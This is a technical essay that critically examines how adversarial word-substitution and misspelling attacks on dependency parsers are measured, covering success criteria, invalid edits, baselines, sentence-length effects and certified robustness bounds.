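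The contrast between parsing and sentiment is harder to interpret because the two tasks used different attacks. The sentiment examples came from PWWS, which replaces words with synonyms and so tends to preserve sentiment. Zhang and colleagues matched the two sets for perplexity (142 and 144) and for BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share (0.94 and 0.92). But BLEU doesn't distinguish a harmless replacement from one that changes the sentence's structure. Replacing "am" with "fire" breaks up the same word sequences as replacing it with "was". A cleaner test would be to annotate one set of edited sentences for both sentiment and syntax.

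Some of the gap would probably remain, because a sentiment label is a single decision and a tree over 20 words involves 20. If each head had an independent 7.7 percent chance of changing, 80 percent of 20-word sentences would end up with a different tree, even though the old tree would still be right for more than nine words in ten. This is only an illustration, since real changes are not independent, but it shows that most heads can stay the same even when 80 percent of trees change.

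### Classifier attacks have the same problem

The gap between the tasks looks much smaller if one compares filtered attacks on both. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, a synonym attack, and had people label a shuffled mix of original and altered texts. The labels for the original and altered versions agreed in 92 percent of 100 film-review examples. For textual entailment, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, they agreed in 85 percent of 100 examples, the same share that Wang and colleagues found for trees.

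Later checks of classifier attacks gave some lower figures. In *AdvExpander* (2020), people labelled only 71.5 percent of TextFooler's examples correctly when the task was to decide whether two questions mean the same. Most of the trouble came from poor synonyms, such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer", though that edit leaves the tree unchanged. *SSCAE* (2024) tested BERT-Attack, which gets its replacement words from BERT, and found human accuracy of 84.7 percent on Yelp reviews and 75.6 percent on an entailment task. People also make mistakes on unedited text, so the attacks did not cause all of these errors. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that every sentiment attack it tested preserved sentiment less well in exchange for a higher success rate. It says that in a way these attacks "cheat" by flipping the sentiment of the text itself.

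Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether edits had preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an older genetic attack 2.70, both well below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues propose. So TextFooler often left the label correct while visibly changing the meaning, which is possible because a label records little of a text. For parsing, their more worrying finding is that 38 percent of the edits introduced grammatical errors. An ungrammatical sentence may not have a tree that annotators can agree on.

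### What invalid examples do to a success rate

Zheng and colleagues' black-box attack succeeded on 51 percent of sentences with the largest budget, and judges found that 25 percent of the sampled edits had changed the structure. Zheng and colleagues don't report how they sampled the edits, and any estimate of how many successful attacks left the correct tree unchanged depends on that.

If the judges saw only successful attacks, 75 percent of the successes were valid, and the valid success rate is 0.75 × 51, or about 38 percent. If they saw all attempts, 51 of every 100 attempts succeeded and 25 were invalid. The valid success rate is then between 26 percent, if all 25 invalid attempts were among the successes, and 51 percent, if all 25 were among the 49 failures. The last two columns below, which neither paper reports, are calculated this way, assuming that the judged sentences came from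 the runs with a 15 percent budget.

| Attack | Reported success | Structure kept | Valid successes if judges saw only successes | Valid successes if judges saw all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, black-box | 51% | 75% | 38% | 26–51% |
| Zheng and colleagues, white-box | 77% | 80% | 62% | 57–77% |
| Wang and colleagues | 44% | 85% | 37% | 29–44% |

The upper ends of these ranges are unlikely because the search tends to select invalid edits. It picks the replacement that most lowers the parser's score against the old tree, and that score also drops when the edit changes the correct tree and the parser gets the new tree right. Suppose a word has ten candidate replacements, each with a 5 percent chance of changing the correct tree. At least one of them will do so about 40 percent of the time, and the search will tend to pick it. A filter that is right about 95 percent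 of individual candidates can therefore let through a share of invalid successes much larger than 5 percent.

The parser can still make a mistake on an invalid example. If an edit changes the correct tree and the parser returns neither the old tree nor the new one, the parser is wrong, but the old gold tree can't show which words it got wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that three annotators marked the parser's errors directly on 50 sentences from the black-box attack and found at least one error in 42 percent of them. That is close to the estimate of 38 percent, but it is weak evidence for the estimate because the 42 percent includes errors the parser would have made without the edit, and a sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

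### Did the filters remove invalid successes?

Wang and colleagues suspected that some of the older attack's successes were invalid. Their filter ablation comes closest to testing this. They ran their own attack on the same parser four times, adding one filter each time.

| Filters | Attack success rate | UAS under attack | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 89% | 72.21 | 326.06 |
| + word similarity | 75% | 79.87 | 286.92 |
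| + grammar checker | 71% | 81.52 | 254.95 |
| + perplexity limit | 44% | 88.95 | 139.99 |

Success falls by half, a drop of 45 points. Some of the lost successes were surely invalid attacks, though not necessarily all. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the older attack turned "He used better than 5,000 words heaping scorn on the witnesses" into "He used better than 5,000 times heaping scorn on the dollars". In the original, "words" is the object of "used". It is hard to read "times" as its object, or to say what the new sentence means.

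But a filter also lowers the attack's success rate by removing valid candidates. The four sources of replacement words offered about 59 candidates per word before filtering, counting duplicates, and only about 3 passed all four filters. For example, if a word has 20 candidates that all preserve the tree and two of them fool the parser, an attacker who can try all 20 always succeeds. If a filter keeps three of the 20 at random, the chance that at least one of those two remains is 28 percent, so the success rate falls from 100 to 28 percent even though all the candidates are valid.

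The real filters seem to reject valid edits. For example, the older attack replaced "developing" with "securing" in "a contract for developing cable systems". Every word keeps its head, but the similarity filter would probably exclude this edit. The perplexity limit caused the largest drop, 27 points, and it tests whether a word is expected in its context, not what the word attaches to.

The corrected rates in the earlier table fit Wang and colleagues' suspicion better than the ablation does. If both panels saw only successes, the two attacks have valid success rates of 38 and 37 percent, so invalid examples account for nearly all of the seven-point difference between their uncorrected rates. Given the sampling error and the different judges, I would say only that this is consistent with their explanation. To settle the matter, annotators could judge the successes that disappear at each step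 of the ablation. An easier control would be to delete the same number of candidates at random and see how far the success rate falls.

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) tests the filters themselves. When a program is used to check which edits are valid, an apparently successful attack may be due to that program's mistake rather than the victim model's. To measure how often programs that score similarity of meaning can be fooled, Morris replaced at least three words in a sentence with antonyms and checked whether the program still rated the two versions as similar. This happened less than half as often as ordinary attacks on the classifiers succeeded. This specific result doesn't carry over to parsing, because most antonyms leave the tree unchanged, but the method does if one starts with edits that are known to change the tree and counts how many pass the filters.

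### Prepositions

Replacing prepositions is a good way to make such edits. It also did by far the most damage to the word-based parser when Zheng and colleagues tested each part of speech separately.

| Words replaced | Black-box success | Fall in UAS | White-box success | Fall in UAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 67% | 11.10 | 87% | 15.58 |
| Verbs | 48% | 7.42 | 73% | 13.36 |
| Adverbs | 37% | 3.13 | 40% | 4.09 |
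| Nouns | 24% | 2.00 | 65% | 10.53 |
| Adjectives | 23% | 1.89 | 37% | 4.48 |

Zheng and colleagues explain that most errors occur in structures that are inherently hard to attach. That may be right, but replacing a preposition is also one of the easiest ways to change the correct attachment. In "She sold the house of her parents", the phrase "of her parents" attaches to "house". If "for" replaces "of", the natural reading is that she sold it on their behalf, so the phrase attaches to "sold". The part-of-speech tag stays the same, the sentence is fluent, and one word in seven is within the 15 percent budget. Verbs, which come second in the table, raise the same problem because they determine which objects and clauses can follow. The attack therefore succeeds most often on words whose replacement is most likely to make the original gold tree wrong. Without human judgements for each part of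 speech, we can't tell whether the parser failed on a hard attachment or the edit changed the correct one. The 75 and 80 percent figures don't help, because they come from sentences with no replaced prepositions.

The result could still hold, because Zheng and colleagues say in their introduction that they do not count errors on arcs directly connected to a replaced word. In their annotation scheme, the preposition itself depends on "house" or "sold", so this rule excludes the arc that moves in this example. If they applied the rule to this result, a parser that followed the new attachment would not count as fooled, and the 87 percent would reflect errors elsewhere in the sentence. In their results section, however, they define success only as causing the model to make errors and do not repeat the exclusion.

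### What part-of-speech changes can show

Checking part-of-speech tags takes much less work than asking annotators for trees. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) did this in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* for an attack on misinformation classifiers. The attack takes its replacements from RoBERTa and does not require them to have the same part of speech as the words they replace. They tagged 2,130 pairs of texts that differed in a single replaced word and had equally long tag sequences. No tag changed in 43.8 percent of the pairs, exactly one changed in 39.95 percent, and two or more changed in the remaining 16 percent or so.

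They conclude that replacements often preserve syntactic structure. The tags alone can't establish that, because swapping words with the same tag, such as "of" and "for" or "cheese" and "chopsticks", can change the correct tree. A changed tag doesn't prove that the tree changed, either. They often found switches between common and proper nouns, which will usually leave every head where it was. More than half of the single-word edits changed at least one tag, even though a language model had chosen words to fit the context, so the figure is more useful as a warning about unfiltered attacks.

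A human check of the same attack shows that a sentence can lose its meaning and still have a clear syntactic structure. Judges decided that only 7 percent of the samples preserved the meaning, 63 percent changed it and 30 percent were nonsensical. This was an especially hard test, because the samples all came from a fact-checking task and 96 percent targeted an adversarially trained classifier. In one nonsensical sample, "pants" replaced "together" to give "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants", but an annotator would have little trouble drawing the tree for that sentence.

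### Misspellings and the intended tree

Spelling mistakes avoid many of these problems because they don't normally replace one word with another. Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares (2023), in *Another Dead End for Morphological Tags?*, dropped, added or swapped letters, or replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. They changed only content words, because one wrong letter can make a short function word unrecognisable, and they changed each word at most once. They tested three parsers on treebanks in 14 languages, with ten randomly misspelled versions of each test set at every level of misspelling. These are the average LAS values for parsers that used no part-of-speech tags.

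| Content words misspelled | Graph-based (biaffine) | Transition-based | Sequence labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.35 | 75.66 | 68.29 |
| 10% | 78.59 | 74.93 | 66.71 |
| 50% | 75.27 | 71.66 | 60.52 |
| 100% | 70.59 | 67.04 | 52.92 |

The biaffine parser's score fell by less than a point when one content word in ten had a typo, and by about nine points when every content word did. The typos were random, so typos chosen to do the most harm would presumably lower the score further. All the parsers also read words letter by letter and were trained in a way meant to make them less sensitive to spelling.

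Part-of-speech tags made the parser more vulnerable here, whereas in Zheng and colleagues' experiments they made it harder to attack. The biaffine parser with universal tags fell from 77.44 to 59.23, well below the version without tags. This is probably because Zheng and colleagues replaced words only with others that had the same tag, while a misspelling can also make the tagger assign the wrong tag. With tags predicted from the correctly spelled text, the parser still scored 72.45 when every content word had a typo.

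Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares scored every parse against the original trees and did not ask people whether those trees still applied. Assuming that they did seems safe for a sentence with a few typos, and safer than for most word replacements, but less safe when every content word has a typo. They also warn that the typos they introduced may differ from those people make. The assumption is easier to justify for historical spelling, since an older spelling of a word is still the same word. *Syntactic Language Change in English and German* tested parsers on German text with simulated historical spellings, and separately with the kind of errors that scanning software makes, on which the biaffine parser was again the most robust.

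Random typos can also produce real words, as Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares acknowledge. For example, dropping the "n" from "The cook served his friend rice" gives "The cook served his fried rice", a grammatical sentence in which "his" and "fried" both depend on "rice". In the original, "his" depended on "friend" and "friend" on "served". An annotator who sees only the new sentence will draw the new tree, but one who knows about the typo may well draw the old one. Whether this edit preserved the correct tree depends on whether T(x') describes the sentence as written or the sentence the writer meant.

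## Which changes in the tree count as a successful attack?

Researchers can agree on the correct tree for an edited sentence and still disagree about whether the attack on it succeeded. Zheng et al. and Wang et al. both define an adversarial example by F(x') ≠ y, meaning that the parser's output for the edited sentence differs from the correct tree, but in their experiments they look for errors that the edit added. The groups that use reference parsers count disagreements between parsers, including those that existed before the attack.

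### What the experiments count

| Criterion | The attack succeeds if | Do errors from before the edit count? | Do labels count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula F(x') ≠ y | F's tree differs from the gold tree | Yes | Yes, if the trees have labels |
| Zheng and colleagues | F makes a new error on an arc that is not attached to a replaced word | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | F's accuracy is lower than on the original sentence | No | Only when they use LAS |
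| Han and colleagues | F's tree differs from a reference parser's, or the three trees are not all the same | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | F's tree differs from a reference parser's, or from the tree on which both references agree | Yes | No |

Wang and colleagues measure accuracy by UAS when they compare their attack with the older one, and by LAS in their main experiments.

If a "new error" means a word whose head was right before the edit and is wrong after it, some of these criteria imply others. A fall in UAS implies a new error, because the number of wrong heads can rise only if at least one word goes from right to wrong. A new error implies both F(x') ≠ y and F(x') ≠ F(x). None of these implications holds in reverse.

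Zheng and colleagues don't count mistakes in arcs to or from a replaced word. If the only new mistake is the replaced word's head, UAS falls but the attack fails. The rule is sensible because these arcs are the most likely to have a new correct answer. But how much of a sentence it exempts depends on the word. In "She sold the house yesterday", replacing "sold" exempts every arc except the one from "house" to "the". Replacing an adjective usually exempts a single arc.

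UAS and LAS can also disagree. Suppose the parser originally gave a word the right head but the wrong label, and the edit makes the head wrong too. UAS falls, but LAS stays the same because the word was already an error under LAS. Wang and colleagues' search would keep this edit because it averages the falls in the two scores, but the edit would not count as a success under their main criterion.

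### One sentence, six criteria

An attacker might replace word 5 of a ten-word sentence without changing the correct tree. Before the edit, the parser gives word 3 the wrong head and gets the other nine right. After the edit, it gets word 3 right but gives word 7 the wrong head. None of the changed arcs connects to word 5.

| Criterion | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| F(x') ≠ y | One head is wrong | Success |
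| F(x') ≠ F(x) | Two heads moved | Success |
| More than two heads moved (ε₂ = 2) | Two heads moved | Failure |
| New error | Word 7 is newly wrong | Success |
| Fall in UAS | 90 percent before and after | Failure |
| Mismatch with references that both return the correct tree | Word 7 differs | Success |

The edit caused the parser's mistake on word 7, but the UAS criterion misses it because the correction of word 3 cancels it out. Cases like this are probably uncommon among the attacks that researchers report as successful, because both word-replacement searches choose edits by how far they lower the parser's accuracy. Such cases could be more common among the reported failures.

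Zheng and colleagues exclude "the arcs directly connected to the modified parts" without saying whether they mean arcs in the gold tree or in the parser's output. If the parser in the example had instead wrongly attached word 7 to word 5, the replaced word, the wrong arc would touch the replaced word but the correct arc would not, so the attack could count either way.

### Sentences that were wrong before the attack

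An unedited sentence always satisfies the bound, because σ(x, x) = 0. Taken literally, the formula therefore counts every sentence the parser gets wrong as an adversarial example of itself. An attacker who edits nothing would have a success rate equal to the share of sentences with at least one wrong head.

Comparing accuracy before and after the edit avoids this problem. Counting a mismatch with reference parsers as a success still has it, but both papers that use references also report the mismatch on unedited test sentences. The table compares those baselines with the results of two fairly weak attacks, giving the share of sentences in which at least one head differs.

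| Paper | Sentences | F against stack-pointer | F against BiST | F against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Unedited | 34.2% | 35.3% | 40.7% |
| Han and colleagues | After one gradient step | 37.0% | 64.1% | 67.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unedited | 36.7% | 59.3% | 21.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | After Zheng and colleagues' black-box attack | 52.2% | 71.4% | 30.2% |

The last column follows each paper's own rule for consensus, so its figures are not comparable between the papers.

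A large part of each sentence-level rate exists without any attack. The black-box attack has a rate of 30.2 percent against both references, but the rate is already 21.0 percent with no attack. The same attack succeeds 51 percent of the time by its designers' criterion. The criterion alone does not explain the gap, because these figures come from separately trained parsers and the references may exclude many hard sentences by disagreeing on them.

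Subtracting the baseline gives only a rough correction, because an edit can also remove a disagreement, which makes the difference between the two rates a net change. Against the stack-pointer parser, the black-box attack raised the mismatch from 36.7 to 52.2 percent. At least 15.5 percent of sentences are therefore new mismatches, but the share could be as high as 52.2 percent if the attack also removed all the old ones. For the last column of Zhang and colleagues, even this lower bound does not hold, because the references agree on a different set of sentences after the edit. A better measure would take only the sentences on which all three parsers agreed before the edit and count how often F then disagrees with a new consensus of the other two.

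The gradient attack was built to fool F, yet it raised F's disagreement with the stack-pointer parser by only 2.8 points, compared with 28.8 points for BiST. The edits may have mostly confused BiST, or F and the stack-pointer parser may have made the same new mistakes. People who checked 50 of these sentences found errors by F in 64 percent of them. This suggests that shared mistakes are at least part of the explanation, although F may have made some of those errors before the sentences were edited.

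BiST's baseline before any attack also differs between the papers, at 35.3 percent in one and 59.3 percent in the other. Both papers compare the same two parser designs on the same unedited test set, so the difference must come from how the researchers trained or scored the parsers. It is therefore unsafe to compare the two papers' sentence-level rates against BiST.

When Zhang and colleagues swapped the roles of the biaffine and stack-pointer parsers, making the stack-pointer parser the victim, the baseline against both references fell from 21.0 percent to 9.2 percent. An evaluator therefore needs a new baseline for each combination of victim and references.

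Work on images usually avoids the issue by attacking only inputs that the classifier gets right. A parser evaluation could do the same, but the sample would then consist mostly of short sentences. If a parser has a 95.5 percent chance of getting each head right, independently of the others, it gets 63 percent of ten-word sentences entirely right, but only 16 percent of 40-word sentences.

### Why long sentences are easier to break

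If one changed head is enough for an attack to count as successful, attacks on long sentences are more likely to succeed. Suppose an edit changes each head with a probability of 2 percent, independently of the others. A 24-word sentence then keeps all its heads with probability 0.98²⁴, or about 62 percent, so the probability that at least one head changes is about 38 percent.

I assume independence only for illustration, and real changes tend to cluster. For instance, a new root always changes at least two heads. The unedited sentences of Han and colleagues give an idea of how much clustering matters. F and the stack-pointer parser disagreed on 3.2 percent of words. If those disagreements were independent, 54 percent of 24-word sentences would contain at least one, but across all lengths, 34.2 percent of sentences did.

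Requiring more than one changed head makes the criterion stricter, but sentence length still has an effect. These probabilities again assume 2 percent per head.

| Sentence length | At least one head changes | At least two heads change | At least 10 percent of heads change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 18% | 1.6% | 18% |
| 24 words | 38% | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| 40 words | 55% | 19% | 0.8% |

An attack on the 40-word sentence is three times as likely to count as a success as one on the ten-word sentence if at least one head must change, and about twelve times as likely if at least two must. Requiring a minimum share of changed heads favors the shorter sentence instead, because one changed head is 10 percent of a ten-word sentence, whereas a 40-word sentence needs four to reach that share.

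Longer sentences give an attacker more heads to change and, when the budget is a percentage of the words, more chances to cause an error. A budget of 15 percent allows one replacement in a ten-word sentence and six in a 40-word sentence. A parser can therefore look much less robust when tested on long newspaper sentences than on short questions.

The share of changed words does not have this built-in dependence on length, and both papers with reference parsers report it next to the sentence-level rate. It gives a very different impression of a weak attack, such as the black-box attack in the table above, which raised the consensus mismatch from 1.7 to 2.8 percent of words. The sentence-level rate is still the relevant one for someone who needs whole trees to be right, but papers should also report it for separate ranges of sentence length.

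### Errors in a phrase that nobody edited

A criterion can also specify where in the tree an error must occur. Besides their main attack, Zheng and colleagues edited one phrase of a sentence and counted errors only inside a different phrase.

The attacker changes words in the opening phrase, "In a stock-index arbitrage sell program", and targets the closing phrase, "to lock in a price difference". After the edit, the parser attaches "difference" to "in" instead of "lock". This counts as a success because both "difference" and its correct head, "lock", are in the target phrase.

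Each phrase is a subtree, which is a word and everything that depends on it directly or indirectly. The two phrases must each have 4 to 12 words and may not overlap. The arc that links the target phrase to the rest of the sentence does not count, so giving "lock" a new head would not make the attack succeed. Excluding this arc is a useful safeguard because new words elsewhere in a sentence can change what a whole phrase attaches to, but are less likely to change the correct arcs within it.

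Because the target phrase stays unedited, the researchers let the attack replace up to three words in the edited phrase with any other words in the vocabulary, without the usual requirements on part of speech and fit with the context.

The black-box version tries every pair of phrases, inserts randomly chosen words in the first, and stops when UAS falls in the second. The white-box version first ranks the pairs by how strongly the target's arcs depend on the words of the other phrase:

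S(source, target) = Σ ‖∂M(target) / ∂eᵢ‖₂, summed over the words i in the source phrase.

Here the source is the phrase to edit, eᵢ is the vector of word i, and M(target) is the summed margin from the main white-box attack, restricted to arcs inside the target. The attack starts with the highest-ranked pair and replaces three words at once to avoid getting stuck on single replacements that have no effect.

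Of the 2,416 test sentences, 1,420 had a suitable pair of phrases, and 1,340 had a pair separated by at least one word. A sentence counts as broken if the attack works on at least one of its pairs.

| Parser and attack | Phrases may be adjacent | At least one word between them |
|---|---|---|
| Words only, black-box | 34.73% | 21.72% |
| Words only, white-box | 40.06% | 28.66% |
| Words and part-of-speech tags, black-box | 19.61% | 10.06% |
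| Words and part-of-speech tags, white-box | 25.35% | 15.82% |

These rates are well below the 77 percent that the main white-box attack reached on the word-based parser, even though this attacker could choose from far more words. The two attacks used different sets of sentences, but much of the difference probably comes from the narrower criterion for success, which excludes every error outside one phrase.

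The results also indicate how far the effect of an edit reaches. For the word-based parser under white-box attack, the percentages correspond to about 569 broken sentences when the phrases may be adjacent and 384 when they must be separated by a gap. The first setting also allows pairs with a gap, so roughly two thirds of the breakable sentences can be broken across a gap. For the other three rows, the share is between 48 and 59 percent.

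A gap of one word is short, however, and Zheng and colleagues give no rates for larger gaps. The experiment therefore shows that errors can spread beyond the edited phrase and its immediate neighbour, but not how quickly the effect fades with distance. The attack can also turn the edited phrase into nonsense, so the rates are weak evidence of what happens when someone replaces a word with a plausible alternative. The length effect applies here too, because one successful pair is enough and sentences with more phrases give the attacker more attempts.

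Part-of-speech tags helped the parser here too. For the main attack, Zheng and colleagues suggested that tags make the parser more robust because each replacement keeps the old word's tag. That cannot fully explain these results, since the replacements here could have any part of speech. The target phrase is not edited, so its tags will mostly stay the same, and they may help the parser analyse it despite edits elsewhere.

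Zheng and colleagues compare the phrase-level attack to a targeted attack because the attacker aims at a particular phrase. Under the definition used for images, a targeted attack on a parser would have to produce a wrong tree that the attacker chose in advance, or at least one chosen wrong arc, such as one that makes the wrong noun the subject of a verb. The phrase-level attack has an easier goal because any mistake inside the target phrase counts.

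### Output that is not a tree

All of these criteria compare trees, but some parsers return structures with cycles or several roots. *Syntactic Language Change in English and German* tested six parsers on treebanks in both languages. TowerParse produced 1,498 cycles and 440 outputs with more than one root. The stack-pointer parser returned several roots 28 times, and the others rarely made either mistake.

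Attachment scores barely reflect cycles or extra roots in a parser's output. On the German treebanks, TowerParse had a UAS of 86.2 percent, less than a point below the biaffine parser's 87.0. The researchers used the scoring script from the 2018 parsing competition, which rejects cycles and second roots, so they presumably repaired TowerParse's output or relaxed the check first.

An invalid output always satisfies F(x') ≠ y, since the gold tree is valid, but it can be almost entirely correct. If an edit makes a parser give a ten-word sentence a second root and changes nothing else, nine heads are still correct. Word-by-word scoring counts this as one error, which is reasonable if the user needs individual links between words, but a program that can process only trees might reject the whole output. Under the competition's rule, one such sentence would reduce the score for the entire test set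 to zero, which is far too harsh for measuring attacks.

A third option is to convert the output into a valid tree before scoring it. This repair may change other heads, so the score reflects both the parser and the repair program. Whichever option evaluators choose, they should also apply it to the unedited sentences and report the number of invalid outputs before and after the attack. Otherwise, a parser that often returns cycles will seem vulnerable to edits that had no effect on it.

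Whether a tree is invalid depends on the treebank. *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a new version of an Arabic parser improved on the old one by allowing several roots during decoding. This suggests that some correct analyses in the parser's treebank have more than one root. If so, a second root would not be an error in itself.

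### Language models as parsers

Large language models write their parse as text, so nothing forces the result to be a tree or even to include every word. How often the output fails to meet these requirements depends heavily on the setup. In *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4o parsed sentences without examples in the prompt. Its output violated the constraints on trees, and its UAS was 12.4 percent. The paper concludes that language models cannot produce coherent structured output.

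That conclusion is too broad. Matsuda and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on treebank sentences, and it reached 95.2 percent UAS on English web text. Their models wrote each parse as a table with one numbered row per word, which can represent cycles and multiple roots. On the English test set, they found only three cycles in the output of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and no multiple roots.

Missing words were a larger problem than cycles for some systems. Matsuda and colleagues' models recovered between 99.5 and 100 percent of the words in that test set, while an earlier approach that writes trees with nested brackets recovered 95.3 to 97.8 percent. A missing word has no head to compare. In a format that gives heads as position numbers, a skipped word can also shift the numbering of every later word, so one omission could look like many wrong attachments.

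*POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing* (Afridi, Ali and Passarotti, 2026) gives explicit rules for scoring faulty parser output. In its experiments, two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, were prompted to parse 2,077 English sentences with the words already numbered. Missing words and unreadable responses score zero, but an ill-formed tree still receives credit for each correct word. A separate, stricter check for valid trees does not affect the score. In every setup, at least 99.7 percent of responses followed the required format, and at most 14 triggered a warning about the root.

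These rules work well for measuring accuracy, but they could mislead someone measuring attacks. When Qwen was asked to reason in writing before parsing, three of its responses broke off before the parse was complete. If an edit made a response run too long, UAS for that sentence would fall to zero, and the edit would count as a very successful attack under almost every criterion, even though the model might have understood the sentence's structure. An evaluator should count incomplete responses separately from wrong attachments.

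Sentences that were already parsed wrong are also a much bigger problem for these models. The best prompted setup had a UAS of 82.1 percent, compared with 90.7 for a conventional supervised parser on the same sentences. If errors were independent, the prompted setup would get only 14 percent of ten-word sentences entirely right. Under the literal formula, most sentences would count as successful attacks before anyone edited them.

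Afridi and colleagues also note that their settings do not make the hosted models deterministic. The same prompt can produce different outputs, which breaks the assumption that F assigns one tree to each sentence. F(x) and F(x') can then differ by chance, as can two parses of x. To attribute a change to the edit, an evaluator would have to parse x several times and check whether the trees for x' differ from those for x more than the trees for x differ from each other.

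## Does a failed attack show that the parser is robust?

One edited sentence that stays within the bound and fools the parser proves that an adversarial example exists. If an attack finds no such sentence, either no allowed edit fools the parser or the search missed the ones that do. An attack success rate is therefore a lower limit on the share of vulnerable sentences, if the successes are valid.

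Two attacks by Zheng and colleagues suggest how much a search can miss. With a 15 percent budget, their black-box attack failed on 49 percent of sentences. Their white-box attack on the same parser, with the same tests for replacement words, failed on only 23 percent. So at least 26 percent of all sentences had an adversarial example that the black-box attack did not find, more than half of its failures.

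### Checking every allowed sentence

Suppose that an attacker may replace 12 of the words in a 20-word sentence, and that the 15 percent budget allows up to three replacements. There are 12 ways to choose one word, 66 ways to choose two and 220 ways to choose three. With c candidates for each word, the number of edited sentences is

12c + 66c² + 220c³.

| Candidates per word | One replacement | Two | Three | Total |
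|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 600 | 165,000 | 27,500,000 | 27,665,600 |
| 3 | 36 | 594 | 5,940 | 6,570 |

Suppose an attack may replace up to three words in a twelve-word sentence. Zheng and colleagues take at most 50 candidates per word from BERT, before they check parts of speech. With 50 candidates for each word, there are 27,665,600 possible changed sentences, and their black-box search tries at most 150 of them. The filters of Wang and colleagues leave about three candidates per word on average. With three candidates for each word, there are 6,570 possible changed sentences, and their search tries at most 36 of them because it visits each word only once.

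At an assumed speed of 1,000 sentences per second, a parser would need about seven seconds for the smaller set and nearly eight hours for the larger one. With the stricter filters, an evaluator could therefore parse every allowed version of a short sentence and know for certain whether any of them is an adversarial example.

Real words don't all have three candidates, but this variation affects the number of edited sentences much less than sentence length does. For a given total number of candidates, an even spread produces the most combinations. If six of the 12 words had six candidates each and the others had none, there would be 4,896 edited sentences instead of 6,570. A 40-word sentence with 24 replaceable words, three candidates per word and a budget of six has 109,366,866 edited versions.

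An exhaustive check also needs a fixed list of candidates. Wang and colleagues compute each candidate's perplexity against the original sentence, so one replacement does not affect which others their perplexity filter allows. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, changed an older attack on text classifiers because it recomputed the candidates after every replacement, which made the set of allowed texts hard to define. Even with a fixed list, they could not check every version of a film review, because the median review in their dataset had 10³¹ versions.

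Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) report in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that the largest number of word replacements a model can always withstand is hard to compute in general. For larger numbers of replacements, they measure how common adversarial examples are, with a statistical guarantee. They use this measure to explain why a model such as BERT copes well with real-world noise but is easy to fool with a few chosen words.

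Sampling can support such a claim without ruling out an attack. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 of the 27,665,600 sentences at random and the parser gets them all right. The evaluator can then be 95 percent confident that the parser would get at most 0.3 percent of the whole set wrong. This would be reassuring if the edits were accidental, but 0.3 percent of the set is about 83,000 sentences, and an attacker needs to find only one that the parser gets wrong.

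### How far arc scores can move before the tree changes

For an arc-factored parser, one can prove without parsing every edited sentence that a tree will not change. The proof needs a limit δ on how much any arc score can change when x is replaced by x', a sentence of the same length.

Take any rival tree ŷ, and let k be the number of words whose heads differ between F(x) and ŷ. The two trees share all their other arcs, so changes to the scores of those arcs affect both totals equally. Each of the k arcs found only in F(x) can lose at most δ, and each of the k arcs found only in ŷ can gain at most δ. The lead of F(x) over ŷ therefore shrinks by at most 2kδ. This gives a sufficient condition:

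F(x') = F(x) if s(x, F(x)) − s(x, ŷ) > 2kδ for every rival ŷ. ∎

For example, a two-word sentence might have the arc scores root→1 = 5, root→2 = 4, 1→2 = 6 and 2→1 = 6. Only one word may attach to the root, so there are two possible trees.

| Tree | Score | Score if root→2 rises to 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| root→1, 1→2 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 11 |
| root→2, 2→1 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 5.5 + 6 = 11.5 |

The first tree leads by 1. Both heads differ, so k = 2, and the first tree is safe if 4δ < 1, or δ < 0.25. If δ is exactly 0.25, the first tree's arcs can fall to 4.75 and 5.75 while the second tree's arcs rise to 4.25 and 6.25, so both trees score 10.5.

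In the last column, only the score for root→2 rises, but both words' heads change. The best-scoring head for word 1 is still word 2, by 6 to 5, and the best-scoring head for word 2 is still word 1, by 6 to 5.5. As in "Dogs bark", these two choices form a cycle. Someone who compared the heads of each word separately would miss the change in the tree. Zheng and colleagues' summed margin adds up comparisons of this kind, so it cannot prove that a tree is safe.

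The corresponding condition is simpler for an image or text classifier. If no class score moves by more than δ, the prediction stays the same when the best class leads the runner-up by more than 2δ, and the other classes can be ignored. For a parser, the tree with the second-highest score may not be the one that can overtake the best tree at the smallest δ. A tree that trails by 1 and differs in one head cannot overtake it if δ is below 0.5, but a tree that trails by 3 and differs in four heads could do so once δ exceeds 0.375.

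To check the condition without listing every rival, one can lower the score of every arc in F(x) by δ, raise the score of every other arc by δ, and run the tree search again. Arcs that F(x) shares with a rival still cancel, and the remaining arcs have the scores least favourable to F(x). If F(x) is still the only best tree, the condition holds for every rival. In the example, the first tree scores 10.6 and the second 10.4 when δ = 0.2. When δ = 0.3, the first scores 10.4 and the second 10.6.

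The difficult part is finding δ. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes LipsLev, a training method that would provide such a limit for text classifiers. It constrains a convolutional network so that its scores change by at most a fixed amount for each character that an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. If a parser's arc scores changed by at most 0.1 per edit, δ would be 0.2 for two edits, and the tree in the example would be safe against them. This guarantee would hold only for edits that leave the number of words unchanged.

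### Interval bounds

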